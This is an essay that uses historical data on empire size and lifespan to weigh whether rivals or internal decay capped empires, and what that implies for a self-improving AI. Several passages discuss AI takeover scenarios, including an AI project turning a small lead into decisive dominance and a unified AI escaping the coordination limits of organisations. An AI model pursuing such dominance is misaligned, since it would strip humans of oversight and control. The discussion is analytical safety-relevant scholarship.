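# What limited the size of empires: rivals or internal decay, and would AI lift the limit?

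## Why compare empires with self-improving organisations?

An empire is a large state that rules many territories from one centre. In *Size and duration of empires*, the political scientist Taagepera (1978) tried to measure the area of past states from historical atlases. He defined an empire broadly as any large sovereign political entity whose parts are not themselves sovereign, whatever its internal structure or what it calls itself. By that definition, the Soviet Union and modern Canada are empires, as are Rome and the Mongol realm. Polity is a wider term for any independent political unit, from a chiefdom of a few villages to an empire.

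Large empires have existed for about 5,000 years. None has governed the whole world, and few have lasted a thousand years. Taagepera observes that most collapsed or shrank after a few centuries near their greatest extent, and some after only a few years. Explanations fall into two groups, internal limits and external checks. Internal limits would hold even if an empire had no rivals. They arise because messages travel slowly, distant governors stop obeying, and each added province costs more to rule. External checks come from other polities that resist the empire, ally against it or conquer it.

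The choice between these explanations also bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. In the classic version, a system slightly better than humans at general problem-solving designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until human ability is far behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a more modest claim, that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Sceptics answer that organisations are already cleverer than any one person and work to improve themselves, yet none has ever taken over the world.

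### The argument from organisations that never exploded

Set out in steps, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Organisations out-think the individuals who work in them.
2. Organisations can redesign themselves, including the parts that do the thinking.
3. They have had thousands of years in which to do it.
4. None has exploded in power.

The sceptic concludes that self-improvement in a system smarter than a human does not by itself produce an explosion, and so is not enough reason to expect one from AI.

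Whether an organisation out-thinks its members depends on the work. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, argues that organisations do out-think their members. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation and measures intelligence only by the skills the organisation's goals require, so an oil company is not considered less intelligent because it cannot compose music. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts this "only in a limited sense". It borrows three categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (superintelligence through speed, through quality of thought, and through the number of minds at work) and places corporations closest to the last, though Bostrom reserves the term for groups far more capable than any that exist.

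Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* distinguishes more sharply between tasks that can be divided among many people and tasks that can't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than its strongest player. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people in a single game of chess, even though they coordinated their moves in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Arbital holds that high strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. If so, an empire may be far better than any individual at building roads and counting taxpayers, but no better than its ruler at deciding whom to attack.

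François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, is a well-known advocate of the claim that organisations redesign themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Chollet's essay at length. Chollet held that self-improving systems are everywhere. His examples include better robots building better robots, money making money, and military empires: "the larger your empire, the greater your military means to expand it further". The LessWrong post gives the corporate equivalent, an organisation that can raise funds and use them to buy computing power, hire analysts and pay for AI research.

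Arbital replies that this redesign is shallow. A corporation's intelligence comes almost entirely from its people, and the corporation cannot rewrite how they think. Few firms have set up internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on outcomes such as whether a product will ship on time, and Arbital suspects that the results embarrass overconfident managers. A firm also cannot copy one employee's knowledge into another. *What fully automated firms will look like* treats this as the great handicap of human organisations, which must spend years teaching each newcomer, and expects AI firms to escape it.

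In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps a set of tools to itself and uses each tool to improve the others until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help their makers build better ones. The team produced the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and demonstrated them in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a small group with a few large insights gains little by keeping to itself. Yudkowsky argued that a competitor's success depends on how quickly its output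 becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought this happened fast enough in the evolution of human brains but too slowly in Engelbart's laboratory.

On the historical record, the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Chollet held that civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for a very long time and that progress has been roughly linear. MIRI replies that the exponential growth of world economic output refutes him. But world output can grow exponentially without any single organisation pulling away from the rest. Hanson's account of past transitions fits this. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement have changed the growth rate of the world economy, and in farming and industry the gains were spread fairly widely among competitors, mainly because information leaked. The sceptic's fourth premise therefore survives only in a narrower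 form than Chollet's version: total output did take off, but no single organisation took all the gains.

MIRI also objects to inferring from slow self-improvement in organisations that AI would improve slowly. If "self-improving" covers any process with a positive feedback loop, it includes a fission bomb, in which neutrons release more neutrons. Many examples of slow loops are therefore no reassurance about a fast one. This is a fair objection to relying on precedent alone. The sceptic can answer it only by identifying what held organisations back and showing that the same thing would hold back AI.

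### Internal limits or external checks

Chollet described both internal and external limits on self-improving systems. He argued that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and that a system with cleverer parts is harder to coordinate. He added that "antagonistic processes" arise in response to self-improvement and suppress it. For an empire, these would include its enemies. Arbital also lists both kinds of limit for corporations. Corporations operate no faster than the people in them, and those people do not all work toward the same goals. Corporations are also restrained by others of equal size, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and public opinion.

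Hanson puts more weight on internal limits. In a later restatement of his position, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, he objects that a rapidly self-improving AI would have to be extremely good at managing its "now-enormous internal coordination problems". One participant replies that the comparison with large firms fails here because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal settings to raise its score on some objective, in effect rewrites the brain of every "employee" in the network to serve one goal. The commenter suspects Microsoft would be far more powerful if its chief executive could wire the share price into the nerves of the staff. The analogy is loose, since a trained network is one system and an economy of many AI systems may not be, but it is right to focus on internal coordination.

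The two explanations have different implications for an organisation that outruns its rivals. If rivals alone limited organisations, it would face no limit, and the failure of every past empire to take the world would show only that none got far enough ahead. In Arbital's account of how an AI project might do so, a two-month lead over the next project, small on a human scale, becomes enormous once the leading system thinks many times faster than its competitors. But if the limits were internal, beating every rival would not be enough. The victor would still need distant agents with interests of their own to carry out its orders, and the outcome would depend on whether AI can remove that difficulty.

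Internal limits and external checks probably both constrain some organisations. If both begin to bind at about the same size, removing one will let an organisation grow only slightly until the other weakens too.

### What empires can test

Companies are poor evidence on whether rivals or internal decay limit growth. A firm that grows too strong meets competition law, tax authorities and courts, and according to Arbital, its managers may face personal penalties however much the firm stands to gain. When such a firm stops growing, it is hard to tell whether it would have stopped on its own. An empire is sovereign by definition, with no court or regulator above it, so its limits must come from its own workings, its rivals or the terrain.

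The record of empires is also long, and part of it is measurable. Taagepera drew growth and decline curves for more than 100 historical states and expected an error of about 10 per cent in the areas. Power matters more than area, but he considered measuring it "pure guessing". He called area a "very indirect" guide to political importance, but defended using it on the grounds that a large empire without power would soon cease to be large.

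Geography is the most obvious of several things that confound the test. An ocean or a desert can stop an empire that has neither strong rivals nor disloyal governors, and the same mountains that slow a courier also shelter an enemy. The cases are also less independent than their number suggests. Taagepera found that, apart from the Americas before Columbus, the regions of the world interacted too much for him to separate them satisfactorily. The number of empires and their lifespans also depend on whether Alexander the Great created an empire or seized the Persian one, and whether the Soviet Union was a new state or tsarist Russia under another name. In doubtful cases Taagepera favoured the larger or more durable entity and passed over "times of trouble" between periods of unity within the same borders. That choice is reasonable for measuring area, but it hides some internal breakdowns from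 which a state recovered.

The hardest confound is that rivals and internal decay interact. A long frontier war raises taxes, and high taxes provoke revolts. A governor considering rebellion looks abroad for an ally, and invaders often arrive during a civil war. A historian can therefore attribute the same empire's fall to decay or to conquest without getting any fact wrong.

Even so, the two explanations differ in four predictions. One concerns the hazard, the chance that a polity ends in a given year if it has survived until then.

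| Evidence | If internal limits set the bound | If external checks set the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Size and message speed | The largest empires grow when messages travel faster or rulers find better ways to delegate | Faster messages help rivals too, so size follows the balance of strength |
| Hazard at different ages | It rises with age as costs and disloyalty build up | It stays roughly level, since a stronger neighbour can appear at any time |
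| Places where rivals are weak | Expansion stops, or the empire splits, though no neighbour could have forced it | Expansion continues until it meets a strong polity or a natural barrier |
| Manner of ending | Provinces break away, or governors and generals divide the realm | A rival or an alliance conquers it |

Slow messages could cap an empire's size without making it more fragile with age, because they are as slow in its three-hundredth year as in its tenth. A risk of collapse that stays constant as empires age would therefore count against gradual decay but not against distance as an explanation. A link between message speed and empire size would be ambiguous, because a ruler who hears news sooner can also move armies sooner. If only one side has the faster system, its growth may reflect its neighbours' weakness. Taagepera explains the European overseas empires in roughly this way. Conquest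 outpaced the spread of technology for a while, and the advantage reversed as the conquered peoples caught up.

How an empire ended is probably the least reliable guide to whether rivals or internal decay limited it, since chroniclers record the final defeat, and the conqueror may only have finished off a state that had already failed. Cases where an empire's rivals were weak offer the cleanest comparison because they come close to an experiment that removes one suspected cause, but such cases are rare.

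### Territory is not intelligence

The main objection to the comparison is that conquest makes an empire larger but not more intelligent. An empire that annexes a province gains land, taxpayers and recruits, but its officials think no better than before. In an intelligence explosion, the AI improves its own thinking. Arbital lists what an AI could do that no organisation of humans can: improve its own algorithms at a low level, do sequential reasoning faster, and grow by adding copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. On this view, the fact that conquest never led to runaway growth is no evidence about what happens when a mind improves its own design.

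The comparison is partly justified because empires sometimes redesigned themselves through administrative inventions. Relay posts, which kept fresh horses at stations along a road, carried news and orders faster than a single rider could. Salaried officials held posts that the ruler could take away, unlike local lords, whose power was their own. Taagepera thinks that early rulers had no way to delegate power that they could later withdraw, so governors whom nobody watched closely tended to become independent princes. He suggests that satrapies, provinces under appointed governors, may have been the "secret weapon" with which the Medes and Persians built an empire nearly four times the size of any before it. Such inventions are the closest historical parallel to an organisation that improves its own workings, because they changed how quickly news reached rulers and how faithfully officials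 carried out decisions, while human abilities stayed the same.

But breakthroughs in organising large states were rare. Taagepera's tentative scheme has three in five millennia (cities, delegated rule, and the commercial and industrial revolution with the fast communications that followed), and he sees little change in long-distance organisation during the thousand years after the Persian advance. These states barely had the loop that defines an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement helps produce the next. A relay post delivered the king's letters sooner but did not make his ministers much better at inventing faster ways to send them, whereas a better AI researcher might well be better at building its own successor.

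The comparison is still useful because both sides of the AI dispute rely on claims about coordination. Hanson expects a fast-growing AI to run into the troubles of a large organisation. MIRI agrees with Chollet that recent science has progressed at a roughly steady pace, but blames this on "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and expects a single unified agent to avoid the problem. Empires offer evidence on this disagreement because they show how far one centre can hold a growing body of people together, and whether rivals or its own parts stop it first. The history of empires has almost no bearing on whether gains in thinking ability lead to further gains.

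## How large did empires become?

Around 1920 the British Empire, the largest in history, covered about a quarter of the world's dry land, while Upper Egypt, the largest state of 3000 BC, covered less than a thousandth. Figures like these come largely from measurements that Taagepera published in the 1970s, which several later lists build on.

### Measuring areas from atlases

Taagepera measured empires on atlas maps by tracing their borders with a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area inside an outline, or by laying a grid over the map and counting squares. He then used the map's scale to convert the result to real area. For many ancient empires, he had to work out the sequence of conquests and losses from encyclopedias and history books before he could draw a map. He counted only dry land.

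Taagepera needed rules for territories that an empire only partly controlled. He counted a tributary territory from the date its tributary status became continuous, even if the empire never absorbed it. He stopped counting a breakaway province once its growing autonomy became noticeable, even if its rulers still did homage to the emperor. He ignored spheres of influence beyond the border, and where an empire had no clear edge in desert or forest, he followed the consensus of the atlases.

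An empire's measured size can depend heavily on whether breakaway provinces are counted. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, credits the caliphs of Baghdad with 4.6 million square kilometres in 847, but notes that they were still formal overlords of 9.5 million. His expected error of 10 per cent allows for imprecise maps and tracing, but not for a different rule about which provinces to count.

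The table gives some of his 1978 areas, with each as a share of the 133 million square kilometres of dry land outside Antarctica.

| Date | State | Area (million km²) | Share of dry land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1450 BC | Egypt | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 500 BC | Achaemenid Persia | 5.5 | 4% |
| AD 100 | Han China | 6.5 | 5% |
| AD 100 | Rome | 4.4 | 3% |
| 750 | Caliphate | 11 | 8% |
| 1300 | Mongol Empire | 24 | 18% |
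| 1800 | Russia | 17 | 13% |
| 1925 | British Empire | 34 | 26% |
| 1975 | Soviet Union | 22.5 | 17% |

Rome was the largest empire for only about 200 years, after Han China collapsed. The 1997 paper raised the British peak slightly, to 35.5 million square kilometres in 1920, and kept the Mongol peak at 24 million. It also recorded the Soviet break-up of 1991, which reduced Moscow's territory from 22.3 million to 17.1 million.

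### Three phases of growth

Taagepera plotted the area of the largest empire at each date and saw it rise in three steps, one for each of the breakthroughs he proposed. The largest empire covered between 0.15 and 1.3 million square kilometres from about 2850 to 700 BC, and between 2.3 and 24 million from 500 BC to AD 1600. Since 1600 it has been larger again, covering at least 6 million in every entry of his table.

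The minimum size of the world's largest empire also rose. Before 700 BC, the largest empire repeatedly fell below 0.5 million square kilometres. After 500 BC it never fell below 2.3 million, even in periods when the great empires had broken up. But a list of record-holders hides long declines. In the late 1100s the largest state was that of the Jurchen in northern China, at 2.3 million, less than half the size of Persia seventeen centuries earlier.

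Taagepera was less sure that a separate phase began in 1600, because the rise from the Mongol record to the British one was no sharper than the rise from the Caliphate to the Mongols. The number of large, stable states did seem new to him. Six of the fifteen largest polities in history still existed in 1997: Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia. The size of the world's largest state could fall back to its medieval minimum only if all six broke up.

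### A curve for the three largest empires

Taagepera also tried to describe the same growth as one continuous trend. He added up the areas of the three largest empires at each date, which smooths the record because one large empire often grows at the expense of another. He then fitted a logistic curve to the peaks. A logistic curve has the shape of a stretched S: growth is close to exponential at first and slows as it nears a ceiling. His equation was

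S = 133 / (1 + 10e^(−0.0012t))

Here S is the combined area in millions of square kilometres, t is the year AD (negative for years BC), and e is about 2.718. The ceiling of 133 is the area of all dry land outside Antarctica. At the rate of 0.0012, the combined area doubles in a little under six centuries while it is still far below the ceiling. The constant 10 sets how early or late the curve rises.

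The constant can be checked against two dates. For AD 100, e^(−0.12) is 0.887, so the denominator is 9.87 and S is 13.5, compared with a combined 13.2 for Han China, Rome and Parthia in Taagepera's table. For 1925, e^(−2.31) is 0.099, so the denominator is 1.99 and S is 66.7, compared with a combined 70 for Britain, the Soviet Union and France.

At other dates the curve is much too high. It gives 43 million square kilometres for 1300, when the Mongols and the next two states held 26.5 million between them, and 69 million for 1975, when the three largest states held 42 million. A curve through the peaks should pass close to the Mongol Empire, which was one of the highest, even if it lies above most of the data. Taagepera also assumed the ceiling, setting it at the whole of the dry land before fitting anything, so the curve cannot be used to test whether empires face a lower limit.

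If the curve is extended forward, the three largest states hold about three-quarters of the land by AD 3000, and a single world state emerges later still. Taagepera called these projections "data-suggested possibilities rather than firm assertions". He wrote that they depend on the belief, which nobody can prove or disprove, that the same long-range mechanisms operate throughout history. He also inferred that the largest states of his day, among them the Soviet Union, Canada and China, were more likely to break up than to merge into larger ones, although he added that the separate growth curves of Russia, Canada and China pointed towards stability. The Soviet Union broke up thirteen years later.

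### From many polities to one?

The 1997 paper used a different measure, the effective number of polities, which is the square of the total area divided by the sum of the squares of each polity's area. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of a region, the effective number is 10,000 divided by 3,332, or about 3. The land is as concentrated as if three equal states held it. Small states barely affect the result, which helps because their borders are unknown for much of history.

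By this measure the world may have had as many as a million polities before the first states formed. It had 9 in 1925 and 24 in 1995. The trend fits an exponential decline that would reach a single polity around the year 3800. The same calculation using population gives a date of about 4300. Taagepera called all such extrapolations "highly speculative" as long as no model explains what drives the trend.

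Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) extended the work in *More People, Fewer States*. Their chapter *Empires* tabulates the greatest area, rise time and duration of 98 major empires, grouped by how messages were carried: 20 "runner" empires before 600 BC, 66 "rider" empires from then until 1800, and 12 "engineer" empires since. *How Top States Have Become Larger* treats the long-run growth of the largest state's area as exponential and projects a single world state around the year 4400. The largest state's share of population gives a date of about 5300. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* projects from the effective number of states, which gives 3700 by area and 5000 by population, and combines all the estimates into a date of about 4600.

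These dates differ by up to 1,600 years although they are all based on the same five millennia of history, so none of them deserves much weight. Taagepera and Nemčok stress that projections are not predictions, and conclude only that a world state is highly unlikely much before the year 3000.

Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, of the University of Essex and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, faults the book for neglecting the norm of territorial integrity that has taken hold since 1945. Before then, states could expect to keep what they conquered. Apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since. If he is right, a trend made up largely of successful conquests is a poor guide to the next few centuries, let alone the next twenty-five.

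### Errors in the lists

The ancient historian Sean Manning checked Taagepera's figure for Achaemenid Persia in Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires*. Taagepera's figure is 5.5 million square kilometres, which goes back to an American atlas of 1968. Manning added up the modern countries that Persia once ruled, left out a few marginal ones, and got 6.9 million. That is about a quarter more, well beyond the stated 10 per cent, and some of the difference may be desert that one source counts and another does not.

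The size of Han China is no more certain. In *From the ‘Great Convergence’ to the ‘First Great Divergence’*, Scheidel (2007) puts Rome and Han at about 4 million square kilometres each, which is close to Taagepera's figure for Rome but far below his 6.5 million for Han.

Some entries in Taagepera's list may describe empires that never existed. He includes a Median empire of 3 million square kilometres in western Asia in 600 BC, just before the Persians. According to Book and Sword, specialists began to doubt this empire in the 1980s, because archaeologists have found no monumental buildings, standardised storehouses or royal stamps from such a state, and by the 1990s most no longer believed it had existed. If there was no Median empire, the jump in size that Taagepera dated to around 600 BC came half a century or more later and was the work of the Persians alone.

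In 2006, Peter Turchin and two colleagues compared Taagepera's list with newer atlases and reported that it omitted eight empires. Manning checked their work in Book and Sword's *A Correction on Lists of Empires* and found that Taagepera had included four of the eight. The other four were missing: Aksum in the Horn of Africa, Srivijaya in Indonesia, the Western Xia in China and the Marathas in India. The revised lists also changed the areas of about ten empires, most by roughly half, without identifying the maps used.

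*Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) is a better starting point. It is an open set of digital borders for more than 1,600 political entities since 3400 BC, which anyone can inspect and correct. Where the borders ran is still uncertain, and the Seshat project, which publishes the data, warns on its *Cliopatria* page that the maps give only one version of the territory that past polities held.

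These errors are too small to explain the jump in empire size around 500 BC. Even if Persia had half the area Taagepera gave it, it would still have been twice the size of any earlier empire. The errors do make closer comparisons unreliable, such as whether the Han empire was larger than Persia.

A more basic objection is that area counts a square kilometre of steppe the same as a square kilometre of rice fields. Around 180 BC the Xiongnu, nomads on China's northern border, briefly controlled 9 million square kilometres, more than Han China ever did. Random Lives' *What was the biggest state?* (2026), which lays the Cliopatria borders over a gridded reconstruction of past population, puts the Xiongnu's peak population at 6.4 million and Han China's at 51 million. Taagepera conceded in 1997 that many records came from nominal control over thinly peopled land, such as Australia, the Canadian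 tundra, and the desert between Mesopotamia and Syria. States have now claimed all such land except Antarctica, so, he argued, any new record would require taking land from another state.

### Counting people instead of land

Population may therefore be the better measure of what an empire governs. According to a rule of thumb from online discussion, premodern empires levelled off at around 60 million people, to within a factor of two. On this view, the few that grew past this limit by conquest soon split, as the Mongols did within a generation. If so, the limit would be the number of people one centre can rule, whatever the distance.

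Random Lives gives these peak populations:

| Empire | Peak population (millions) | Multiple of 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 45 | 0.8 |
| Han China | 51 | 0.9 |
| Song China (listed as Southern Song) | 74 | 1.2 |
| Ming China | 87 | 1.5 |
| Delhi under the Tughlaqs | 100 | 1.7 |
| Mongol Empire | 120 | 2.0 |
| Mughal India | 180 | 3.0 |
| Qing China | 430 | 7.2 |

A Han census of AD 2 counted 59.6 million people. Scheidel estimates that the Roman Empire had 65 to 75 million in the mid-second century, though he does not rule out a higher figure. Two of the larger empires fit the claim that oversized empires soon split. According to Taagepera's 1997 paper, the Delhi sultanate shrank from 3.2 to 1.8 million square kilometres between 1312 and 1350, and Mughal India shrank from 4.0 to about 2.5 million between 1690 and 1710.

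The rule works tolerably for the period before about 1600 but fails for Qing China. By 1800 the Qing ruled more than 300 million people, and from 1760 to 1860 their territory stayed above 13 million square kilometres. An agrarian empire with no telegraph held together for a century at five times the supposed limit.

Even in the earlier period, there may have been no limit on how many people an empire could hold. When world population hardly grows, an empire with a steady share of it will appear to have hit a fixed limit. Scheidel cites estimates of world population between 170 and 330 million in the first two centuries AD, and Taagepera uses 220 million for the year 800. The Han census total was between 18 and 35 per cent of humankind, and the territory of present-day China held 37 per cent in 1800. The number of people rose at least fivefold between the Han census and 1800, while their share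 of world population rose far less.

Taagepera's effective number of polities by population follows a similar course. It fell to about 5 around AD 100, has shown no lasting decline since, and returned to 5 only after 1800. In *Population Density, and Connecting World and Top State Populations*, Taagepera and Nemčok instead find that the share of the most populous state grew with the square root of world population until 1800, though they have no explanation for it. By that rule, when world population doubles, the largest state's population rises 2.8 times, so it outpaces world population rather than levelling off. Both results rule out a fixed limit of 60 million.

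Population figures for the largest state also depend heavily on one region. Since about 500 BC, China has been by far the most populous state whenever a single government held its core lands. A plateau in these figures therefore reflects how many people lived in China's river valleys more than how many subjects a government can control.

None of these population figures is firm. In his blog series *Collections* (ACOUP, 2023), the historian Bret Devereaux warns that the standard atlas of population history, by McEvedy and Jones, is "mostly built on sand", and Taagepera relied on that atlas in 1997. Estimates for Rome range from 45 million in one source to up to 75 million in another, a wider gap than the one between most ancient empires and the supposed limit.

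### Ceiling or luck?

Taagepera fitted his curve to the peaks because he thought that they might show the limit of what societies could organise at the time, and that the troughs were more or less random. But whether or not a limit exists, the largest of a hundred empires will always look exceptional, just as the tallest of a hundred people does. And the more empires there are, the larger the largest one is likely to be.

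If there was a real limit on the size of empires, those with little connection to one another should have peaked at about the same size, a pattern that luck would not produce. To some extent they did. Before 700 BC, Egypt and Shang China both peaked at around 1 million square kilometres, and Assyria peaked at 1.4 million soon after that date. Between 500 BC and AD 1500, Persia, Han, Tang and Ming China, the early Turkic empire of Central Asia and the Golden Horde (a Mongol successor state) all peaked at between about 5 and 6.5 million.

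The Caliphate and the Mongols grew far beyond that range. Taagepera saw no difference in kind between the Mongols' technology and political organisation and Persia's, yet the Mongols held more than four times as much land. Riders and officials could therefore hold together an empire larger than the roughly 6 million square kilometres at which the others stopped.

The Mongol figure is generous, however. Taagepera notes that the Golden Horde and the Mongol realm in Central Asia had been autonomous since 1260, but he kept both in the total until 1309. If he had strictly applied his rule for breakaway provinces, the peak would have been about 20 million square kilometres, and the empire would have begun to shrink as soon as it reached that size. This looks like a limit that an exceptional conqueror could exceed, but not for long.

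Geography could produce the same clustering in size. Han, Tang and Ming all ruled the same Chinese core, which Scheidel describes as shielded by mountains and sea on three sides and open only to the steppe. Their similar sizes may reflect where the good farmland ended rather than how much territory their officials could govern.

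## How long did empires last, and did they age?

A list of empires by peak area doesn't show whether each one held its conquests for twenty years or three centuries. If internal decay limited empires, old ones should have been at greater risk of ending than young ones. Several researchers have tested this with survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that doctors use to study deaths among patients and engineers use to study breakdowns in machines. Its central quantity is the hazard, which here is an empire's chance of ending in a given year if it has survived until then.

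Suppose the hazard is 0.5 per cent in every year of an empire's life. Of 1,000 such empires, 995 survive the first year, about 990 the second and about 606 the first century. The next century again leaves about 61 per cent of those that entered it, and so does every century after that. For a small constant hazard h, the share still standing after t years is close to

S(t) = e^(−ht)

This is the exponential distribution. The mean lifespan is 1/h, or 200 years in the example, but half of the empires have ended by year 139, because a few very old ones pull the mean up. The distribution is called memoryless because an empire's age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. The chance that an empire aged s lasts another t years is S(s + t)/S(s) = e^(−ht), which is the same for a 300-year-old empire as for a new one.

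### Arbesman's 41 empires

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of ending did not depend on its age. The study used 41 empires from Taagepera's data, which run from 3000 BC to AD 600. The fitted hazard was 0.46 per century, which gives a mean lifespan of about 220 years. At that mean, an empire has a 63 per cent chance of surviving another century (e^(−100/220)), whether it is 10 years old or 400.

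Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* lists all 41 durations, so the claim is easy to check. If an empire's risk of falling did not change with age, each percentage in the last column should be about 63.

| Duration reached | Empires | Share of those that reached the previous mark |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 41 | |
| 100 years | 27 | 66% |
| 200 years | 18 | 67% |
| 300 years | 10 | 56% |
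| 400 years | 6 | 60% |
| 500 years | 4 | 67% |

The fit is good, although the lower rows contain so few empires that they could not reveal a moderate change in the hazard.

Arbesman compared the result with the lifespans of biological species and firms, which are also roughly exponential. The usual explanation for species is the Red Queen effect, which the biologist Leigh Van Valen named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay where she is. *Do species age?* describes how species must keep adapting because their competitors keep improving, and any species may fail to keep up, at any age. Applied to empires, this explanation attributes their end to external checks.

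*The mortality of companies* describes two reasons why old firms might be more likely to die. One is senescence, in which a firm accumulates rules and stale relationships until it can no longer adapt. The other is obsolescence, in which the firm works as well as ever but the world around it has changed. Neither seems to matter much overall. Studies of Italian, Spanish and French firms found that most lifespans fit an exponential curve, as they would if the risk of dying stayed the same at every age, with deviations only at the extremes.

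### A larger sample and a typical life

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires from a database that economists had built to study trade. The mean lifespan was 298 years, the median 210 and the standard deviation 310. An exponential distribution with the same mean has a median of 207 and a standard deviation of 298. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and predicted curves, gave a p-value of 0.71, so it does not reject a constant hazard. The test is somewhat too lenient here because Ciliberti took the mean from the same data, but with a p-value this high, correcting for that would probably not change the result. With a mean of 298 years, an empire's chance of lasting another century rises from 63 to 71 per cent.

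Ciliberti also tried to plot how the size of a typical empire changes over its life. He measured size by the number of modern countries whose territory the empire included, a crude measure that he checked against some of Taagepera's areas. He then rescaled every lifespan to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the curves. The average empire starts at about two-thirds of its greatest size, grows for the first 80 per cent of its life, shrinks a little and then ends suddenly, at about its average size over its lifetime.

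The shrinking comes almost entirely from the empires that lasted more than three centuries. The others grew to about one and a half times their initial size and stayed there until they ended. If gradual decay had ended most empires, more of them should have lost territory first, though an empire's finances or army can decay long before it loses territory.

To explain the growth curve, Ciliberti proposed a model in which an empire expands along its borders, its neighbours push back in proportion to their own size, and random outside shocks occasionally hit it. He inferred that large empires probably fell to rare events such as massive invasions or climate crises. The curve cannot support that inference. To solve the model, he replaced the size of the neighbours with the size of the average empire, so their pressure slows growth by an amount that depends on the empire's own size. An empire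 with no neighbours, whose officials became harder to control as it grew, would follow the same equation.

### Are young states safer?

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result with more data. They analysed 324 states from MOROS, their own dataset of state lifespans, and 291 polities from the Seshat databank. In both, a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. They concluded that states lose resilience, the ability to recover from a shock, and suggested possible causes: environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that extract wealth for a few.

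States do not age as people do. Human mortality doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so hardly anyone lives past 100. A state's risk of ending rises at first and then levels off, which is why *The vulnerability of aging states* can allow for some states lasting millennia. The headline of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is misleading because it implies that states expire at about that age. The article quotes Scheffer and colleagues' more careful statement that new states "appear to have some benefit of youth", which fades over roughly the first two centuries.

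Luke Kemp, one of the co-authors, cites further evidence in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). Europe's first farmers and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west both went through repeated crises, and shortly before each collapse their populations recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts. The Pueblo cycles lasted two centuries on average. This is more direct evidence of lost resilience than a list of dates, because it concerns recovery. However, neither group was an empire or had provincial governors.

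The main published criticism is that young states may look safe only because many that fell early are missing from the data. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that fell after fifteen years may have left too little for archaeologists to find. Historians may also classify it as a revolution, as they often do with the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. Seshat recorded most polities at intervals of 100 years, so a short-lived one could begin and end between two recorded dates. Wand therefore assumed that a state's true risk of ending doesn't change with age, and that its chance of entering the dataset is 1 − e^(−ct), where t is how long it lasted and c sets how quickly states become visible to historians.

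Suppose, for example, that the true hazard is 0.5 per cent a year at every age. If c is 0.02, a state that lasted 10 years has an 18 per cent chance of entering the dataset, and one that lasted a century has an 86 per cent chance. A fifth of all states are then missing, most of them short-lived. Among the remaining states, the apparent hazard is zero at foundation, 0.34 per cent at age 50, 0.44 per cent at age 100 and 0.49 per cent at age 200. This example produces the steep rise over two centuries and the later plateau that Scheffer and colleagues found, even though the true hazard does not rise with age.

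Wand compared the two models by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Scheffer and colleagues' model scored better by about 1.1 points on the MOROS data, a negligible difference, and its advantage was slightly larger on the Seshat data. Wand did not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, and his model does not show that a fifth of states are actually missing.

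Arbesman's list has the same gap, however. With a mean of 220 years, about eight of the 41 empires should have lasted less than 50 years, but only one did, the Rouran of Central Asia (30 years). The two results are closer than they first seem. Scheffer and colleagues took the shortage of brief lifespans as evidence that young empires were strong, whereas Arbesman fitted a single-parameter curve that missed it. Some of the shortage is probably real, since a conquest that falls apart within a decade hardly counts as an empire.

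### When does a state begin and end?

An empire's lifespan can depend heavily on the dates chosen for its start and end. Byzantium lasted 350 years in Arbesman's data. If it began in 395, it lasted about 800 years if it ended when crusaders sacked Constantinople in 1204, and more than 1,000 if it ended with the Ottoman conquest of 1453. In Ciliberti's database, Rome and Byzantium are a single empire, but every Chinese dynasty is a separate one.

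*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes its dates as a qualitative summary of how experts divide up the past. An ending may be the collapse of a whole society, a coup that put a new dynasty on the throne, or the change from the Roman Republic to the Roman Empire. These differences matter for a test of internal decay, because a new dynasty may inherit the old one's officials, tax rolls and frontiers, in which case the empire has survived a crisis that the dataset records as its end. Kemp reports in the BBC article that the rise in hazard remained when his team left dynasties out, and that they ran the analysis with both early and late estimates of disputed dates.

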